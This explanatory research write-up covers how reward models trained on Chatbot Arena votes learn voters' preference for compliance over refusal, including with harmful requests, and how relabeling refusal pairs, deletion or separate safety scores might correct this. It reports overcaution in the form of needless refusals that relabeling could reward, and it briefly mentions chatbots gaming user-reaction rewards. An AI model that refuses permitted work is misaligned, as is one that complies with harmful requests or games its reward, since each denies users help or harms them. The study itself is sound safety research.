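Arena voters usually choose a reply that complies over one that refuses, even when the request is harmful. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and found that it learned the same preference, scoring far below chance on a standard safety test. When they reversed the labels of 1,000 pairs and retrained the model, its safety score rose more than fivefold.

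### A reward model trained on Arena votes

The test was the safety part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt has four replies, only one of which is correct. The reward model scores each reply separately and passes the item if the correct reply gets the highest score. Guessing therefore scores 25%, compared with 50% on the many older benchmarks that have two replies per prompt.

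The safety part has 450 prompts, based on an earlier dataset about when chatbots should decline a request. Three of the four replies to each prompt comply, and the correct one doesn't. Malik and colleagues checked every example by hand and tried to be conservative where users might disagree about what a chatbot should do.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes, starting from a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It scored 8.9%, or about 40 of the 450 prompts. Random scoring would have produced about 112 correct answers, so the model had learned to prefer compliance rather than simply failing to learn about safety.

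A score on four replies is hard to compare with a win rate between two, but extending the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough conversion. If the three compliant replies all have a score of 0 and the refusal has a score of s, the refusal comes first with probability

e^s / (e^s + 3)

A result of 8.9% corresponds to s = −1.23, and a refusal with that score would beat a single compliant reply about 23% of the time. This is between the 34.5% for WIMHF's broad refusal feature and the roughly 14% for ethical refusals in Pasch's data, excluding ties, both of which come from the votes themselves. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the reward model seems to have reproduced the voters' dislike of refusals without greatly exaggerating it.

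Formatting may account for part of the low score. The Arena-trained reward model in RM-Bench rarely chose a refusal when the harmful reply had the richer style. RewardBench 2 collects replies from 20 models and doesn't match them for style, so some short, plain refusals may have lost to long, well-formatted answers partly because of the formatting.

Movva and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) by Ivison and colleagues, for the finding that preference training on Arena data makes chatbots less safe. WIMHF offers a likely reason by tracing the problem to particular Arena votes against refusals.

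*VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar effect in larger models. The study trained versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of replies, first on about 100,000 judged pairs from another dataset and then on 31,340 Arena comparisons in five batches. It reports a decline on the safety part of RewardBench 2 after the Arena updates, although the updated judges did better on four other tests of judging. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which reply follows the instructions, the 14-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 55.0% to 70.2%.

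The training method may have made the drop worse. It adds a penalty when the judge's verdict differs from the recorded vote, and the penalty is larger when the judge's internal activity suggests that the verdict was unreliable. A judge that starts out favoring refusals will disagree with most Arena voters about them, so this method probably weakened that preference more than ordinary training would have.

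### Reversing 1,000 labels

Movva and colleagues took the pairs in which WIMHF's refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected replies, and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose with the number of pairs swapped, reaching 46.2% (about 208 of the 450 prompts) at 1,000 swaps. By the same rough conversion, a refusal would outscore a single compliant reply about 72% of the time. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, such as math and following precise instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

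The 1,000 relabeled pairs had a large effect even though the Arena data contain many other votes against refusals. These pairs were the clearest cases, and nearly all of their new labels favored the same kind of response. Zhang and colleagues' planted formatting pairs had a similarly large effect for the same reason.

The result could mean that the reward model learned to favor refusals only when a request is toxic, which is possible because it reads the prompt as well as the reply. It could also mean that the model learned to give high scores to apologies and refusals whatever the request. RewardBench 2 doesn't distinguish between these explanations because the noncompliant reply is correct in every safety item, so a model that favored every refusal would score 100% on those items.

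The relabeling risks rewarding needless refusals, because it treats every refusal among the 1,000 pairs as correct. Most of them probably were, but even some of the published examples are debatable. If a fifth were needless, 200 of the new labels would reward the behavior that annoyed many Arena users. RM-Bench's harmless requests that only sound alarming would be a good test. If a model trained on the new labels still chose the helpful answers, it would have learned something about harm and not just about the wording of refusals.

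Swapping the labels on a pair also reverses the preference for any other feature that distinguishes the two replies. If the original winner had bold text and the refusal didn't, the refusal now wins without it. Relabeling for safety may therefore also weaken the preference for formatting. None of RewardBench 2's six parts would detect this, but comparing models trained on the original and relabeled data would, if the test pairs differed only in layout.

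Movva and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with either reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown. A benchmark score is an uncertain guide to that behavior. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and a model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its picks. But the tasks covered math, coding, factual questions, reasoning and following instructions, not safety.

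The link between reward model scores and chatbot quality was weaker when Malik and colleagues trained chatbots by reinforcement learning. Reward models with overall scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good chatbots. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped because they had started from a different base model than the chatbot. A 37-point gain on the safety part could therefore make a chatbot much safer or change it only a little.

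### The effect on the leaderboard

Movva and colleagues also recalculated Arena's ratings after swapping the same 1,000 labels. The ratings of 16 out of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of contests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The newer models that did best on Arena tended to lose points, so the researchers suspect that these models refuse less often.

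These are large changes for 1,000 votes. A model that had won half its contests would win about 66% of them after gaining 112 points. If the gain came mainly from the model's own contests, relabeling changed the result of roughly one in six of them. A few cautious models probably produced a disproportionate share of the strongest refusals, so their ratings depended heavily on how voters felt about refusing.

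The adjusted ranking shows how much the ordinary ranking depends on these votes. It isn't simply more accurate, because it counts all of these refusals as wins, including any that were needless. For a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot, a 50-point difference could reflect only how often each version refuses, not how well it answers.

### Reward models trained with safety data

Even after relabeling, the Arena-trained model scored far below the best reward models on the safety part of RewardBench 2, as the table shows. The two language models in the table judged the replies directly, without being trained as reward models.

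| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Arena votes, 3 billion parameters | 8.9% |
| Arena votes with 1,000 labels reversed | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 89.5% |
| Malik and colleagues' own reward model, 8 billion parameters | 89.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion parameters | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 96.7% |

The Skywork model with 3 billion parameters comes from the same Llama 3.2 family as the Arena-trained model but scores 93.1%, so the difference must come mostly from the training data and method, not from the Arena-trained model's small size. The larger Skywork model was still strong in mid-2026, with the highest overall RewardBench 2 score (84.1%) among the earlier systems that *Skill-RM* (2026) lists for comparison.

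Other comparisons also suggest that the choice of preference data affects safety. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork and Tulu 3 preference mixtures and found that Skywork's helped more with safety, while Tulu 3's helped more with factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average score. Tulu 3's weaker safety result fits WIMHF's finding that its labels slightly favor fulfilling requests that break content guidelines.

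*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) credits Skywork's high safety score to a preference dataset made for safety. The paper's own method, which judges replies against written criteria, came within about three points of Skywork on average across three benchmarks, but it was much weaker on safety, scoring 72.4% on that part of RewardBench 2.

Neither a score of 96.7% nor one of 46.2% measures whether the model would also reward needless refusals, or whether it would detect a dangerous mistake, such as the bleach advice, when both replies comply.

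### What reward models generalize and what they memorize

A reward model can predict a vote correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorized that particular pair. The difference matters for safety because a chatbot in training writes new replies, and memorized pairs are of little use in scoring them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, distinguished the two cases by training many reward models on different parts of the same data.

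For each of two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, they trained 25 reward models from a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and left out of the other five. When they left a pair out, they also left out everything else from the same user, so a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from other votes. They then calculated

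memorization = average probability of the real winner when the pair was in training − average probability when it was left out

If the models give the reply that won the vote a probability of 95% after training on the pair and 90% without it, the difference is only 5 points, so a general rule was almost enough to predict the vote. If the probabilities are 90% and 30%, the difference is 60 points. The general rule would have led them to the wrong reply, and they got the vote right only by memorizing the exception.

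To find out what makes a pair an exception, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated the replies for 84 features, such as length, emotion and compliance with the request. They trained a small network to predict the two probabilities and the difference between them, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The table shows some of the results for PRISM. A positive number in the middle columns means reward models predicted the vote better when the preferred reply had the feature and the rejected one didn't. A positive number in the last column means such votes required more memorization.

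| Feature of the preferred reply | Pairs that differ on it | In training | Left out | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies fully | 35.2% | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Complies partly | 23.2% | +0.14 | +0.39 | −0.25 |
| Includes meta-commentary | 11.9% | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Refuses | 1.7% | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Flagged by a moderation filter | 0.6% | +0.21 | +0.23 | +0.06 |

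Reward models did well on new pairs in which the more compliant reply had won, which suggests they had learned a general preference for compliance. They did worse when a reply with a disclaimer or refusal had won. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalize to compliant replies but have to memorize refusals.

The figures for refusals alone don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. Refusing has a memorization value of only 0.02, and the replies differ on it in fewer than 2% of pairs. The evidence is better for disclaimers and meta-commentary, which often accompany reluctance to answer. In Community Alignment, only about 0.01% of pairs (roughly a dozen out of 137,000) have one reply that refuses and one that doesn't, so there is almost nothing to measure.

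Many PRISM conversations are about controversial subjects that a chatbot can discuss without doing harm, so compliance in PRISM is not the same as compliance with a harmful request. But a reward model may learn from thousands of harmless conversations that an answer is better than no answer, then give a high score to instructions for something dangerous.

The last row of the table suggests this could happen. The paper says only that obvious policy violations made votes easier to predict, but the positive numbers imply that reward models did better when the flagged reply won. The models may have learned to predict that flagged replies win. The evidence is thin, because about 330 pairs differ on this feature and a moderation filter can flag a reply for its subject alone. The filter might flag a frank answer about violence but not a refusal to discuss it, in which case the result just reflects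 the preference for compliance again.

### Length and model identity as shortcuts

Length and complexity affected the reward models' predictions more on new pairs than on pairs they had trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that reward models score longer and more complex replies higher by default, and memorize the votes that break this rule. Refusals are usually short, so the rule would lower their scores even if a reward model neither rewarded nor penalized refusing itself.

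In PRISM, the most important predictor was which of 21 chatbots had written each reply. The reward models' input didn't include the chatbots' names, so the models must have identified them from their writing. They ranked the 21 chatbots in closely the same order as the participants did. When a reply from an unpopular chatbot won, the reward models often predicted the vote incorrectly unless they had trained on it.

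This shortcut could make it harder to separate the effects of formatting and refusals. If popular chatbots use more headings, a reward model may use headings to identify their replies and score headings higher because of those replies' other qualities. If unpopular chatbots refuse more often, a correct refusal could score lower because it is phrased like theirs. Style control corrects for model strength when analysts estimate what voters like, but ordinary reward-model training has no such correction.

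Reward models also memorized pairs most when participants had strongly preferred one reply. Ideally, they would learn rules for these obvious cases and memorize only the difficult ones. The training method may partly explain this pattern, since for PRISM it required a bigger difference in scores when the participant's ratings were further apart.

These models are small, and the researchers trained them for three passes through the data although accuracy on new pairs peaked after one. Some of the memorization therefore results from the experimental setup. A partial repetition with three-billion-parameter models gave very similar results. The researchers also caution that their feature estimates are associations, not evidence of how the reward models work internally.

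Verhoeven and colleagues also applied WIMHF's sparse-autoencoder design to the same two datasets. They had difficulty reproducing the published features because many of the features they found were nearly identical to one another. They tried several ways of converting replies into numerical embeddings. Movva and colleagues, by contrast, report that a different embedding model produced very similar features, though they tested this on HH-RLHF. This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the finer distinctions in WIMHF's lists of features. It matters less for relabeling refusals, because other methods, such as Pasch's classifier, can also identify them.

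### Relabeling, deletion and separate scores

A developer who wants to use Arena votes without rewarding harmful compliance can correct the labels, delete the suspect pairs, or leave the votes unchanged and judge safety separately.

Deletion may achieve little, although it seems the more modest choice because nobody has to invent a preference that voters never expressed. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one reply refuses a harmful request and 3,000 in which one reply refuses a harmless request, and that refusals win 10% of the harmful cases and 20% of the harmless ones.

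| Treatment of the harmful cases | Refusals that win, harmful requests | Refusals that win, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 17.5% |
| Delete them | No examples | 20% |
| Label every refusal as the winner | 100% | 40% |

After deletion, only harmless requests remain, and refusals still lose 80% of the time. A reward model trained on these examples would get no signal to treat harmful requests differently. Relabeling adds that signal, with 1,000 examples in which refusing a harmful request wins. However, someone must decide which requests are harmful, and each mistake produces a wrong label rather than just a missing one.

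*SAFER* (2025) offers some support for deletion in a different setting. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in a reward model, then uses them to pick out preference pairs whose labels look wrong. Removing a few of these pairs improved the reward model's safety without making it worse at general chat. But these were safety datasets, so most labels presumably rewarded the safer reply and the suspect pairs were exceptions, whereas votes against refusals are the norm on Arena. No published experiment seems to have compared deletion and relabeling on the same Arena pairs.

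Meta took the third approach with Llama 2 (2023), training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. If a prompt might elicit an unsafe reply, or if the safety score was below 0.15, training used the safety score. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

Under this rule, unlike a sum of the two scores, good formatting can't make up for a safety score below the threshold. Suppose that the tidy list recommending bleach and vinegar gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, and that a plain, correct reply gets 0.5 and 0.4. The sums are 0.95 and 0.90, so the dangerous list scores higher because of its formatting. Meta's rule gives the list 0.05 and the plain reply 0.5. The rule works only if the safety model gives dangerous replies low scores, and a model trained mainly on refusals might not.

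A separate safety model also lets developers learn from users without asking them to judge safety. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a "love" reaction from users. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. The researchers warned that a chatbot can learn to increase reactions in unwanted ways, so developers have to balance the three scores carefully. Arena votes could similarly be used as evidence of what people like to read, while a reward model trained on other data scores safety.
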